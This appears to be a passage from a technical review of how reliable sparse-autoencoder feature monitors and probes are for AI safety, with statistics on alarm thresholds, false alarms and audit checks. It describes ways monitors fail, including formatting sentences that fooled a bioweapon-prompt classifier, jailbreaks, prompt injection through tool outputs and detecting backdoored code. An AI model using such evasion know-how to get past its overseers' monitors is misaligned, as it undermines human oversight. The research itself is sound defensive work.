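The mean is much less sensitive to single flips, but it can lose the signal. A feature with a value of 50 on five tokens out of 1,000 has a mean of only 0.25. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses maximum pooling to keep a short harmful passage from disappearing in a long context. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the maximum worked best on two of its three classification tasks but is more sensitive to outliers than the mean.

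Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers on SAE features to detect prompts about biological weapons, and compared using the maximum with using only the last token. The maximum did better on all the synthetic test sets, but the last token did better on prompts written by people. The researchers suggest that the classifier using the maximum may have overfitted, because it received about 100 times as many active features per prompt. Many of those extra features may be active only weakly and on a single token, which would also make them the most likely to flip.

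### When the feature threshold affects the alarm

The feature threshold often has no effect on a single-feature monitor. With JumpReLU and maximum pooling, if the alarm threshold $a$ is higher than the feature threshold $\theta$, the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the highest encoder score is above $a$. Small changes in a score near $\theta$ therefore don't affect the alarm. When the highest score is close to $a$, a small change can still switch the alarm on or off, as with any monitor that has a yes-or-no output.

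The feature threshold matters if the rule is "raise an alarm whenever the feature is active", because it is then also the alarm threshold. It also matters with TopK, where even a high score becomes zero if k or more other features score higher.

In a weighted sum, each flip moves the score by about the feature's weight times its threshold. Suppose 25 features flip and each moves the score by 0.1. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.5. If all the changes go the same way, it moves by 2.5. A monitor can therefore tolerate many unrelated flips and still fail when something such as a new prompt format pushes its features in a consistent direction.

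### Setting the alarm threshold

Developers normally set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on safe texts and allowing a small share of false alarms. The number of safe texts limits how small that share can be. Suppose the limit is 5% and the developer uses the highest score among $m$ safe texts as the threshold. This is too low only if all $m$ texts happened to score below the level that 5% of safe texts exceed, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. In general, for a false alarm limit $\alpha$ and an accepted risk $\delta$ of setting the threshold too low,

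$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Gao calculates that at least 59 independent safe cases are needed to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, with a 5% chance of exceeding that limit. If that chance stays at 5%, a 1% limit requires 299 cases and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Rewordings of the same text don't count as independent cases, and the formula doesn't measure whether the resulting monitor catches anything.

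Gao tested monitors that used probes on the full activation vector of a Qwen2.5-7B agent to predict whether it would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm limit, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Two others, set for a 10% limit, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and therefore treats the result as insufficiently supported. Still, a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, whether or not the monitor uses sparse features.

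### Ten monitors with perfect scores

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) followed features of GPT-2 small through five stages, from the first hypothesis about them to their use as monitors. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a pen to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained a small SAE with an L1 penalty on 2,000 such sentences and found features that activated strongly when one particular name was the answer.

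Each of the ten most selective features became a monitor for its name. All ten had an AUROC of 1.00 on 50 sentences where the name was the answer and 200 where it was not. But the name didn't appear in any of those 200 sentences, so a text search would also have scored 1.00.

The AUROC stayed at 1.00 when Munigety replaced the places and objects with new ones, and when the sentences had a different structure. But the false alarm rate, averaged over five features, rose from 1% to 3% with the new places and objects and to 4% with the new structure. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure whether the threshold is in the right place. An AUROC of 1.00 means some threshold would separate the two groups without error, so these false alarms came from a threshold in the wrong place.

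To find a better one, Munigety worked out the expected cost per query:

$$p\,(1-\text{TPR})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}\,c_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of queries with an error, TPR is the share of errors the monitor catches, and FPR is the share of correct replies it flags. The example system drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. Munigety assumed that 2% of drafts contain this error, that a missed error costs \$50, and that checking a correct draft costs \$0.42. With no monitor, 1,000 queries would cost \$1,000. The best option used the SAE features alone with an alarm threshold of 15, which caught 99% of the positive cases with no false alarms and reduced the cost to \$8.96. The features averaged 27 to 44 on positive examples even in the restructured sentences, so most genuine activations were well above the threshold.

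Under these assumptions, a 4% false alarm rate would cost only about \$16 per 1,000 queries, but the staff would get 39 false alarms for every 20 true ones. If the behaviour occurred once in 10,000 texts instead of once in 50, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every true one.

The larger problem is that these monitors detect names, not mistakes. The 99% is the rate at which the features detected their names. GPT-2 small chose the right name on every ordinary test sentence, so the test contained few, if any, of the errors the alarm is meant to catch. The dollar figures illustrate a useful calculation, but they aren't evidence that the monitor would save money.

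Munigety also combined the features with a hand-written sentence parser, and assumed in the cost calculation that the parser would fail on 5% of queries. Raising an alarm only when both flagged an error caught at most 94% of positive cases. Raising an alarm when either flagged one became the best option when 20% of drafts had errors. Munigety concludes that requiring agreement is best when misses are weighted much more heavily than false alarms, but the cost formula implies the opposite, since requiring agreement can only increase the number of misses.

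Two other results show that a model can behave in the way a monitor is meant to detect without relying on the monitor's fixed list of features. For eight names that were not in the SAE's training data, three features outside the ten were the most active. When Munigety removed 15 name features at once, the model still gave the right answer 98% of the time.

### Two safety classifiers and reformatted prompts

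In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma tested something closer to a real safety monitor. They trained two classifiers to separate harmful from benign requests, using 1,800 prompts in total. One gave nonzero weights to 415 JumpReLU features from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. The other used 862 features from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. Both used feature values at a single token, so nothing could cancel out across tokens. Mei and Ma set the alarm thresholds to allow at most 5% false alarms on unmodified validation prompts.

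They then changed the prompts in six ways that should not affect whether a request is harmful. The table shows how many decisions changed and how much the active sets before and after each change overlapped. They measured the overlap separately, on 27 SAEs and a different set of prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Overlap of active sets | Decisions changed, Gemma 3 4B | Decisions changed, Llama 3.1 8B |
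|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence added | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting task added | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction about how to respond added | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Request placed in a labelled format | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Punctuation added | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Minor words replaced | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Adding an unrelated sentence switched off 47% of the original features on average, but the classifiers changed only 6 to 8% of their decisions. Most flips don't affect the alarm because the classifiers give most features no weight and some of the remaining changes cancel out. Extra punctuation left far more features unchanged but altered almost as many of the Llama classifier's decisions, so a high overlap between the features active before and after an edit doesn't make a monitor safe.

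Even on unmodified test prompts, the classifiers missed 23.3% and 33.3% of the harmful requests, and their false alarm rates were 7.3% and 6.0%, slightly above the 5% limit.

The score is a weighted sum, so each feature contributes its weight times the change in its value to any change in the score. Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features per prompt that changed a lot, and in the same direction, in at least four of five versions of the prompt. They then tested these features on ten other versions. The typical set of about 20 features accounted for 58% of the variation in score changes on Gemma and 63% on Llama, while random sets of the same size accounted for 1 to 2%. Restoring the selected features to their original values inside the classifier corrected 72% of the errors on both models.

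On average, the features with the largest weights contributed about half as much as the features selected for their recurring changes. A developer who inspects only the largest weights could therefore miss the features that cause the errors.

On Gemma, both harmful and benign requests also scored higher with added context and formatting than with small edits to words and punctuation. The feature changes accumulated instead of cancelling, so a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would give more false alarms on formatted requests.

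Mei and Ma don't report how many of these changes were flips and how many occurred in features that stayed active. Without the encoder scores, we can't tell how much of the error is due to feature thresholds.

They could predict the failures well, however. They took cases that a classifier had originally decided correctly and counted a failure if it got at least two of ten new versions of the prompt wrong. The original score's distance from the alarm threshold predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.863 on Gemma and 0.901 on Llama. Averaging the distance over five other versions of the prompt raised these to 0.965 and 0.964. Estimating the change from only the 20 or so selected features gave 0.935 and 0.958.

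The total size of the feature changes did not help identify errors. On Gemma, reviewing the 20% of cases with the largest changes would have caught 18.8% of the errors, about as many as reviewing a random 20%, while reviewing the 20% with the lowest average distance from the threshold would have caught 94.1%. These distances are negative when the decision is wrong, so calculating them requires knowing the right answer. An operator would have to use the distance without its sign, and the study doesn't test how well that works.

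### Probes on the full activation vector

The usual alternative to a feature-based monitor is a dense probe, a linear classifier on the full activation vector with score $z=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$. Like an encoder score, $z$ changes continuously with $\mathbf{x}$, but no selection rule is applied to it afterward.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compared classifiers trained on raw activations with classifiers trained on SAE features. The task, finding programs with a hidden backdoor, comes from AI control research, which studies how to limit the harm from a model that may be working against its developers. The data had 1,444 pairs of an honest and a backdoored solution to the same problem, 744 of them for testing. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Erramilli took activations from layer 19 and trained one classifier on all 3,584 coordinates and another on features from a public BatchTopK SAE,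 127 of which had a nonzero weight.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.983, and the SAE classifier had 0.953. On programs short enough to fit the SAE's training length, the AUROCs were 0.983 and 0.956, so long inputs don't explain the gap. Erramilli then simulated a setting in which 1% of programs have a backdoor and staff can check the 2% with the highest scores. Out of about 15 backdoors, the dense probe missed 2.05 on average and the SAE classifier missed 4.67, more than twice as many, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.03.

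Erramilli warns that this SAE was outside its training distribution, with 115 active features per token on these programs compared with a reported 240. A classifier trained on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation vector did no better than the one with 127 features, with an AUROC of 0.954 and 4.79 missed attacks. The information was therefore already missing from the reconstruction, and using more features wouldn't have recovered it. If many relevant features scored just below the SAE's threshold on this unfamiliar text, their encoder scores would still contain some of the lost information, but Erramilli doesn't test this.

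The ranking was the same on two other models. On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE classifier missed 9.07 attacks, while a dense probe on the same kind of prompt missed 4.95. On Qwen3.5-9B, the SAE classifier missed 12.73 and the dense probe missed 6.60, although Erramilli used an SAE from the base model on the chat model. A simple classifier that used only the words and characters in the programs missed 9.05, which matched the SAE classifier on Gemma and was better than the one on Qwen3.5.

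These results all come from one task, and other comparisons favour sparse features. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested classifiers for harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews, using GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 features. Maximum-pooled SAE features did better than raw activations. Pooling may explain part of such advantages. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that in an earlier study on Gemma 2 9B, the advantage of pooled SAE features shrank once the dense probes could also pool over tokens.

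### What sparse features can add

The best argument for a monitor built on sparse features may be that people can understand its mistakes. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier for prompts about biological weapons treated a feature for academic formatting, found in phrases like "use 2000 words and italics for headers", as evidence that a prompt was harmless. That pattern held in the synthetic training data, but it is obviously a bad rule.

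The researchers used the discovery to attack the classifier by adding each of three sentences about abstracts, word counts or references to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The same sentences also worked against the dense probe, which had learned the same bad rule in a less visible form. The researchers also looked for attack phrases by inspecting the dense probe's largest weights, but found mostly polite thanks, which had little effect. In this case the sparse features were useful for auditing a dense probe, regardless of which one the developer would run.

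Sparse features also transferred better to unfamiliar formats. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded in base64, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90. But in the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, dense probes did slightly better on prompts written by people, and Bricken and colleagues call them a strong baseline.

They also trained decision trees, which are even easier to read than weighted sums but were less accurate. A decision tree runs a few yes-or-no checks on features in sequence, for example first for a mention of a dangerous pathogen and then for a request for ways to spread it through the air. The cutoffs in the tree they show were all close to zero, so each check depended only on whether a feature was active. Trees are also more exposed to threshold artifacts, because a single flip can send a prompt down a different branch.

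In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent evidence for using sparse features in a safety application. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Their defence changes the model's activity to make it refuse, rather than raising an alarm. They compare the features on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, average over tokens, and keep the features that pass a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. They then shift those features back towards their usual values.

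Steering sparse features gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than the same kind of steering on the full activation vector, in tests on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and 13 types of attack. The features came from only five attacks but also worked against other types, including one in which another model keeps refining the prompt. Effective defence often took tens to hundreds of features.

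The feature thresholds play no part while this defence is running. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the fixed shift in feature values and $\mathbf{r}$ is the reconstruction residual, the new vector is

$$W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{s}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{r} \;=\; \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{s}$$

The feature values $\mathbf{f}$ drop out, leaving the same added vector on every token, so Assogba and colleagues can compute it once and run the model without the SAE. Thresholds influence their choice of features, but a feature crossing its threshold on a new prompt can't weaken the defence. The result supports using sparse features to find useful directions, but it doesn't show that an alarm based on thresholded values would be reliable.

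### Reading the encoder scores

A monitor can take the same approach, using sparse features to choose what to watch but reading their encoder scores without applying the feature thresholds. Tillman and Mossing tested this on GPT-4o, after replacing the SAE's TopK rule with one shared threshold so that whether a feature was active no longer depended on other features' scores. After maximum pooling, encoder scores performed as well as thresholded values. The study didn't measure whether removing the thresholds made decisions steadier when the text changed slightly.

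The change has a side effect when the monitor reads one token or takes the mean. A weighted sum of encoder scores is

$$\sum_j w_j(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_j) \;=\; \Big(\sum_j w_j\mathbf{e}_j\Big)\cdot\mathbf{x} + \text{constant}$$

This is a dense probe with a direction built from encoder rows. It keeps the feature labels and its output can't jump, but it also picks up the low background scores that the thresholds were meant to remove. It should work best with a few well-chosen features, because the noise from thousands of them could add up.

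A monitor can also use the reconstruction residual, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues trained a second classifier on the residual and gave its prediction to their feature-based classifier. This closed the gap to the dense probe in cases where the features had done worse. However, the residual has no label, so part of the monitor's decision can't be interpreted.

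### Combining features and tokens

Requiring several features to agree can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose five features track the same behaviour, each stays active under rewording 76% of the time, and each gives a false alarm on 1% of texts. If they are independent, at least three of the five stay active 91% of the time and give false alarms together on only about 0.001% of texts. But Mei and Ma found that formatting moves many features in a consistent direction, so combining real features would help less, and combining five that all respond to the same suspicious word would hardly help.

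Requiring agreement between neighbouring tokens works similarly. One method averages values over a sliding window of tokens and takes the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes this method among its standard probe types. With a window of 10 tokens, a single firing with a value of 6 adds only 0.6 to the average. If false firings are independent and occur on 1 in 10,000 tokens, the chance of two within 10 tokens of each other in a 1,000-token text is about 0.01%, compared with 9.5% for at least one false firing. The improvement would be smaller if false firings clustered, and averaging could hide a signal that lasts for only one or two tokens.

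*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) smooths its probe scores with a moving average in which each new token counts for 10%. It reports that some probes give false alarms because they put too much weight on technical terms. Smoothing reduces the effect of a single technical term, but not of a harmless text full of them. A soft maximum is a milder option, which gives most of the weight to the highest scores without ignoring the rest. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a soft maximum improved the detection of made-up facts by 0.1 and 1.3 points of AUROC on two Llama models, but the detection was based on the models' activations, not SAE features.

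### Separate on and off levels

When a monitor scores text as the model writes it, the alarm can flicker if the score stays near the threshold. Hysteresis can prevent this by using two thresholds. The alarm turns on above the higher one and turns off only below the lower one. With thresholds of 5.5 and 4.5, a score that moves between 4.95 and 5.05 never changes the alarm's state. *HALMES* (2026) uses hysteresis to decide when to intervene against made-up content in models that process images.

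There seems to be no published test of this on sparse features, and the evidence from elsewhere is modest. *Window Size Versus Accuracy Experiments in Voice Activity Detectors* (2026) added two levels to three programs that detect speech in audio. It found no significant benefit for two of them and a slight benefit for the third.

The method also doesn't help a monitor that acts on the first alarm. For example, the monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) flags an output at the first step that crosses a fixed threshold, after which the developer may stop the model or call in a person. The level at which such an alarm would turn off has no effect, so using two levels is the same as using one higher threshold, with fewer false alarms and more misses.

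### Averaging over rewordings and training on them

An operator can also reword a text several times, run the monitor on each version and average the scores. If the score's random variation is independent across versions, averaging five of them reduces its standard deviation by about 55%. Mei and Ma provide indirect evidence for this approach, since the average over five versions predicted the classifiers' failures on new versions much better than the original prompt did. They didn't test an alarm based on the average.

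Averaging the score over reworded versions of a text doesn't remove a shift that all the versions share. If a certain format raises the score, the operator has to vary the format as well as the words. Each version also requires another run of the model. Rewording is harder to justify when the monitor is supposed to follow the model's own thinking, because the activations on a reworded answer show how the model processes that text, which may differ from what it was doing when it wrote the original.

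Training the classifier on varied prompts moves this extra work to an earlier stage. Mei and Ma added 6,000 modified prompts to the 1,200 originals and retrained both classifiers. This hardly changed the average AUROC on modified prompts, which was about 0.93 for Gemma and 0.91 for Llama with or without the extra data. They also tried training on the modified prompts whose features changed most. Over five runs, the Gemma classifier then missed 17.7% of harmful requests, compared with 20.5% when they chose the modified prompts at random. The difference was smaller for Llama, which missed 23.6% compared with 24.4%.

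## What a monitor or audit should have to show

A feature that flips often can still help someone decide which of a million transcripts to read first, but it isn't reliable enough to justify releasing a model because no deception feature was active. Six checks would catch most of the failures described so far, and how many a monitor needs depends on what people will do with its output. Some of these checks are published proposals, and the others are inferences from the measurements.

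### Margins with every on-off claim

An auditor who reports that a feature was on or off should also report its encoder score, its cutoff, and how much the score normally varies. Without that last number, readers can't tell whether a margin is small. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.05, the chance of a flip ranged from 0.6% to 46%, depending on the noise.

This check catches near misses, where an auditor would otherwise report that the concept is absent. Under TopK, the auditor also needs the score at the cutoff for each token. Margins don't reveal a suppressed feature, because its score can be far below the threshold.

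Keeping the scores mainly requires storage, because the encoder computes every score anyway. At two bytes per score, a dictionary of 16,384 features takes 33 kilobytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a million tokens. Storing scores for only 20 monitored features takes 40 megabytes for the same million tokens.

A monitor or audit should report a margin with every claim that a feature is on or off. In one case from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a rare feature took the last of 128 places with a score only 0.022 above the cutoff, then fell to 155th on a paraphrase with the same content. Nobody seems to have proposed this reporting rule, which is an inference from results like this one.

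### Sensitivity in both directions

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* recommends reporting sensitivity under rewording for every SAE, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. This requires running one set of paraphrases through the model. Sensitivity was the only measurement in the study that distinguished the repaired SAE from the ordinary one. The two were nearly identical in reconstruction error, sparsity and the number of features ever active.

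A monitor should be evaluated on the sensitivity of the features it uses, not only on an average over the dictionary. If a feature stays active on 24 of 30 independent rewordings, its estimated sensitivity is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.90. Narrowing the interval to 4 points either way takes about 400 independent pairs of original and reworded texts. If the feature is active on 0.5% of texts, finding 400 to reword means searching about 80,000.

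The result also depends on how heavily the texts are reworded. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording on five small open models. For the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the overlap averaged across layers was 0.78 after replacing one word with a synonym, 0.59 after replacing all the content words before the target, and 0.54 after a language model rephrased the sentence. For GPT-2's SAEs, the corresponding values were 0.37, 0.18 and 0.13. In their opening example, the strongest features on a request describe growing a pathogen, but after a synonym replacement they describe workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

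Some of these changes were probably correct, because GPT-2's next-word prediction also changed for 21% of the single-synonym versions. A sensitivity figure should therefore come with a measure of how much the model's output changed.

High sensitivity alone is weak evidence, since a feature that is always on has a sensitivity of 1. The auditor also has to change a text's meaning while keeping most of its words, and check that the feature switches off. Audits of benchmarks already use this two-sided design. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a score changes only when it should.

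They also found that such a test can easily fail unnoticed. When they audited five safety benchmarks on two 7-billion-parameter models, some of their edits never reached the scoring program. Their check had looked at a different part of the software, where only 0.2% of the edits to one benchmark and 1.8% of the edits to another had no effect. In the prompts that the scoring program used, none of the edits to either benchmark had any effect.

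The same mistake in a feature audit would give a sensitivity of 1.00, because the SAE would process the same text twice. Checking that the activation vector changed between the two runs would catch the mistake with almost no extra work. Applying this lesson to features is an inference, since the study didn't examine any.

### Repeat runs on the deployed model

A developer should repeat the validation on the exact version of the model to be monitored, with the same weights, number format and software. This catches damage from rounding, pruning and further training, which ordinary performance tests can miss. Each new version requires one pass through the validation texts. Running the same texts at several batch sizes also measures numerical noise. If running 3,000 independent texts twice changes no alarm decisions, the rate of changed decisions is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

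The general principle has published support, since Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. But requiring a new test for every version of the model is an inference from the measurements on rounded and retrained models.

A monitor can also fail without any change to the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. Developers can look for such gaps by regularly sending the monitor test cases that should raise an alarm. If the monitor normally catches 90% of them, the chance that it misses three given cases in a row is only 1 in 1,000. With one test a day, a complete failure would show within about three days.

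### Null controls and a causal check

An auditor who searches a dictionary for relevant features should say how many features the search covered and what share of the findings is likely to be false. Knockoffs and null features are published ways to estimate or check this share, and they mainly require computing time.

The number of null features matters as much as the result. In the study of links between features and single tokens, the test rejected all 16 null features, as it should. But a test that accepts 17% of null features would still reject all 16 about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a test accepts fewer than 1% of null features, it would have to be run on 299 of them and reject every one.

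For a causal check, the auditor ablates each feature and a matched control feature. With 20 features and 200 prompts, this takes 200 ordinary runs and 8,000 edited ones. Ablation with matched controls is standard in published work. The additional control for threshold artifacts, which removes only the change in the encoder score, is inferred from how the cutoff works.

An alarm can be useful without a causal check if its feature still correlates with the behaviour on new data. A causal check becomes necessary when someone claims that the feature explains why the model acted as it did, or that suppressing the feature makes the model safe.

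### Error rates at the threshold in use

The remaining check treats the monitor as a whole. The developer fixes the alarm threshold, runs the monitor on realistic texts that played no part in choosing it, and counts the errors. Gao's sample-size formula, from the work on alarm policies, also works in reverse. If a monitor raises no alarms on $n$ independent benign texts, its false alarm rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

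$$1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}$$

With no false alarms in 3,000 texts, the limit is about 0.1%. One false alarm raises it to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

Independence is the hard part. Suppose the 3,000 texts are really 300 texts in ten versions each. If all versions of a text always get the same decision, the test contains only 300 independent cases and the limit is 1%. For partial agreement, with a correlation of $\rho$ between versions and $v$ versions per text, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

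$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(v-1)\rho}$$

With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 texts count as about 545, and the limit is about 0.55%.

The detection rate has to be measured on a separate sample of harmful examples, which are usually scarce. A monitor that catches 45 of 50 harmful cases has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 80% at the same confidence level. If the harmful cases were written for the test, even that lower limit may not apply to real ones.

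Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how rare the behaviour is. If one text in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with 90% detection and a 1% false alarm rate raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones per million texts. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\;\approx\;0.9\%$$

or about one in 112. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% makes about one alarm in 12 real. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.009%, and proving that would take about 33,000 independent benign texts without a false alarm.

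This arithmetic is standard statistics and applies to any monitor. Gao's work is a published proposal for setting alarm thresholds this way. Collecting realistic texts takes the most work, especially when someone has to read each one to confirm that it is benign.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests on samples can't rule out a bad case that nobody tried. Formal verification can do so for a precisely defined set of inputs. Ladner and Althoff use it to limit how far an SAE or transcoder departs from the model it describes:

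1. They take the activation vectors that a sentence and its reworded versions produce at one layer. The region they test is the convex hull of these vectors, which contains the vectors and everything between them.
2. They build a network whose output is the difference between the model's component and its sparse replacement. For an SAE, this is the difference between the activation vector and its reconstruction.
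3. A verification program tries to prove that no coordinate of this difference is larger than some number $\delta$ anywhere in the region.
4. They search for the smallest $\delta$ that the program can prove, and use attacks to find the largest difference that really occurs. The true worst case lies between the two.

For the SAE on layer 1 of GPT-2, the program could prove a $\delta$ below 1. Because the vector has 768 coordinates, a limit of 1 on each still allows a total error of length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. Adversarial rewording also changed the coordinates of the model's own residual stream by about 1. The gap was wider in later layers, and weak proofs aren't the only reason, because the attacks also found larger real differences there.

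Retraining the SAE on layer 6 to make verification easier lowered the provable limit by about 90%. The new SAE also used 81% fewer features, with an average of 13.9 active. But of the 20 strongest features, the program could prove only two or three would stay among the strongest when the text was reworded. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a stable list of features. Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself.

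Their main results are for GPT-2, whose SAEs and transcoders they describe as using ReLU. JumpReLU should allow only looser limits when a region includes a threshold crossing. As a feature's score crosses its threshold $\theta_j$, the reconstruction jumps by $\theta_j\mathbf{d}_j$ while the activation vector hardly moves. The errors just before and just after the jump differ by that amount, so at least one of them must be half as large or more:

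$$\delta \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\theta_j\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|_\infty$$

Here $\|\mathbf{d}_j\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute coordinate of the decoder direction. If the threshold is 5 and this value is 0.2, nobody can prove a $\delta$ below 0.5 for a region that includes the crossing, however small the region is. This minimum follows from the selection rule, not from an experiment, and ReLU has no such minimum.

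These proofs cover one layer at a time. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every possible output of one block falls inside the region tested for the next. For the layer 6 SAE, the tested region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also note that even a faithful replacement can be incomplete, because a dictionary with too few features may never represent the unsafe concept.

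For a single feature with a fixed cutoff, the flip distance given earlier, $|m_j|/\|\mathbf{e}_j\|$, is an exact guarantee. It is harder to prove how far a rewording can move the vector.

Randomized smoothing is a statistical alternative that can cover a whole classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and takes the most common decision. If at least a share $p$ of noisy runs would give that decision, no shift shorter than

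$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For one feature with a fixed cutoff, the formula gives exactly the flip distance again, so smoothing adds nothing. It could help with a monitor that combines many thresholded features. If the noise goes into the activation vector, only the SAE and the classifier have to run again, which is cheap.

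The drawback is that this method requires a lot of noise. If 100 noisy runs all agree, $p$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and $r$ is $1.5\sigma$. In the 8-billion-parameter models, batch-size noise moved activations by up to 1.3% of their length. Guaranteeing a decision against a shift that large requires a $\sigma$ of about 0.87% of the activation's length in each coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, the added noise would be about 55% as long as the activation itself and would probably flip many features.

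*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) reduces this problem by adding noise only along directions in which similar examples differ. One test used an image classifier that works from sparse SAE features. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier was correct with a guarantee on 63.8% of images, compared with none under ordinary smoothing. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the two methods were nearly equal.

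The comparison at high noise overstates the new method's advantage, because the same $\sigma$ produces much less total noise with the new method. In one example at $\sigma = 1$, shaped noise moved the feature values by 5.15, while ordinary noise moved them by 90.27. The guarantee covers only shifts along the chosen directions, and it protects the predicted image class, so individual features can still flip. Niazi and colleagues didn't test a language model, so using the method for a text monitor is still untested.

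### How much proof each use needs

A feature can suggest a hypothesis, serve as one signal among several, or be the only evidence that a model is safe. The table gives a reasonable bar for each use. These bars are judgements based on the evidence, and no published standard sets them.

| Check | Suggesting a hypothesis | One signal among several | Only evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | Helpful | For every on-off claim | For inactive features too, with a check for suppression |
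| Sensitivity | Optional | For each feature used | Also against deliberate evasion |
| Deployed version | Optional | After every change to the model | Also regular test cases during use |
| Null controls | State how many features were searched | A stated false-finding rate | The same, confirmed on new data |
| Causal check | Optional | For causal claims | Required |
| Error rates | Optional | At the fixed threshold, with overlap between signals | Also for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet |

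A hypothesis needs little proof because further tests can reject it. The main risk is wasted time, as long as nobody reports the hypothesis as a finding.

Combining signals can make a noisy monitor useful. In the example with one harmful text in 10,000, suppose a second monitor with the same error rates checks every alarm and its errors are independent. Out of a million texts, both monitors flag 81 harmful and about 100 benign ones, which raises the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 45%. Shared mistakes would reduce this benefit, so a developer who relies on several signals should measure how often they fail on the same texts.

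Using features as the only evidence of safety usually means relying on silence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. An audit would detect the tendency 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm for 1% of safe models. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.99}\;\approx\;1.1\%$$

If the audit detects just 60% of such tendencies, the chance falls only to 4.3%. The result depends mostly on the detection rate, which auditors can measure only on kinds of misbehaviour they have examples of. The requirement in the bottom right cell of the table may therefore be impossible to meet, and no published feature-based monitor comes close to meeting all the requirements in that column.

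### What laboratories, evaluators and laws require

Current rules ask for evidence about AI models in general terms. Li and colleagues compare Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, with the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and China's national standard GB/T 45654. All three call for documented evaluations, but none requires a specific academic benchmark, and none seems to set a reliability test for internal features. A developer might therefore satisfy the request for documentation with a list of active features that omits margins and error rates.

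Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where a developer's argument can use internal evidence. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that appears across many situations. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic's published alignment assessments have included evidence from features and other internal methods, so a false zero from a feature could weaken the alignment assessment without removing the other three arguments.

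The evaluation group METR examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

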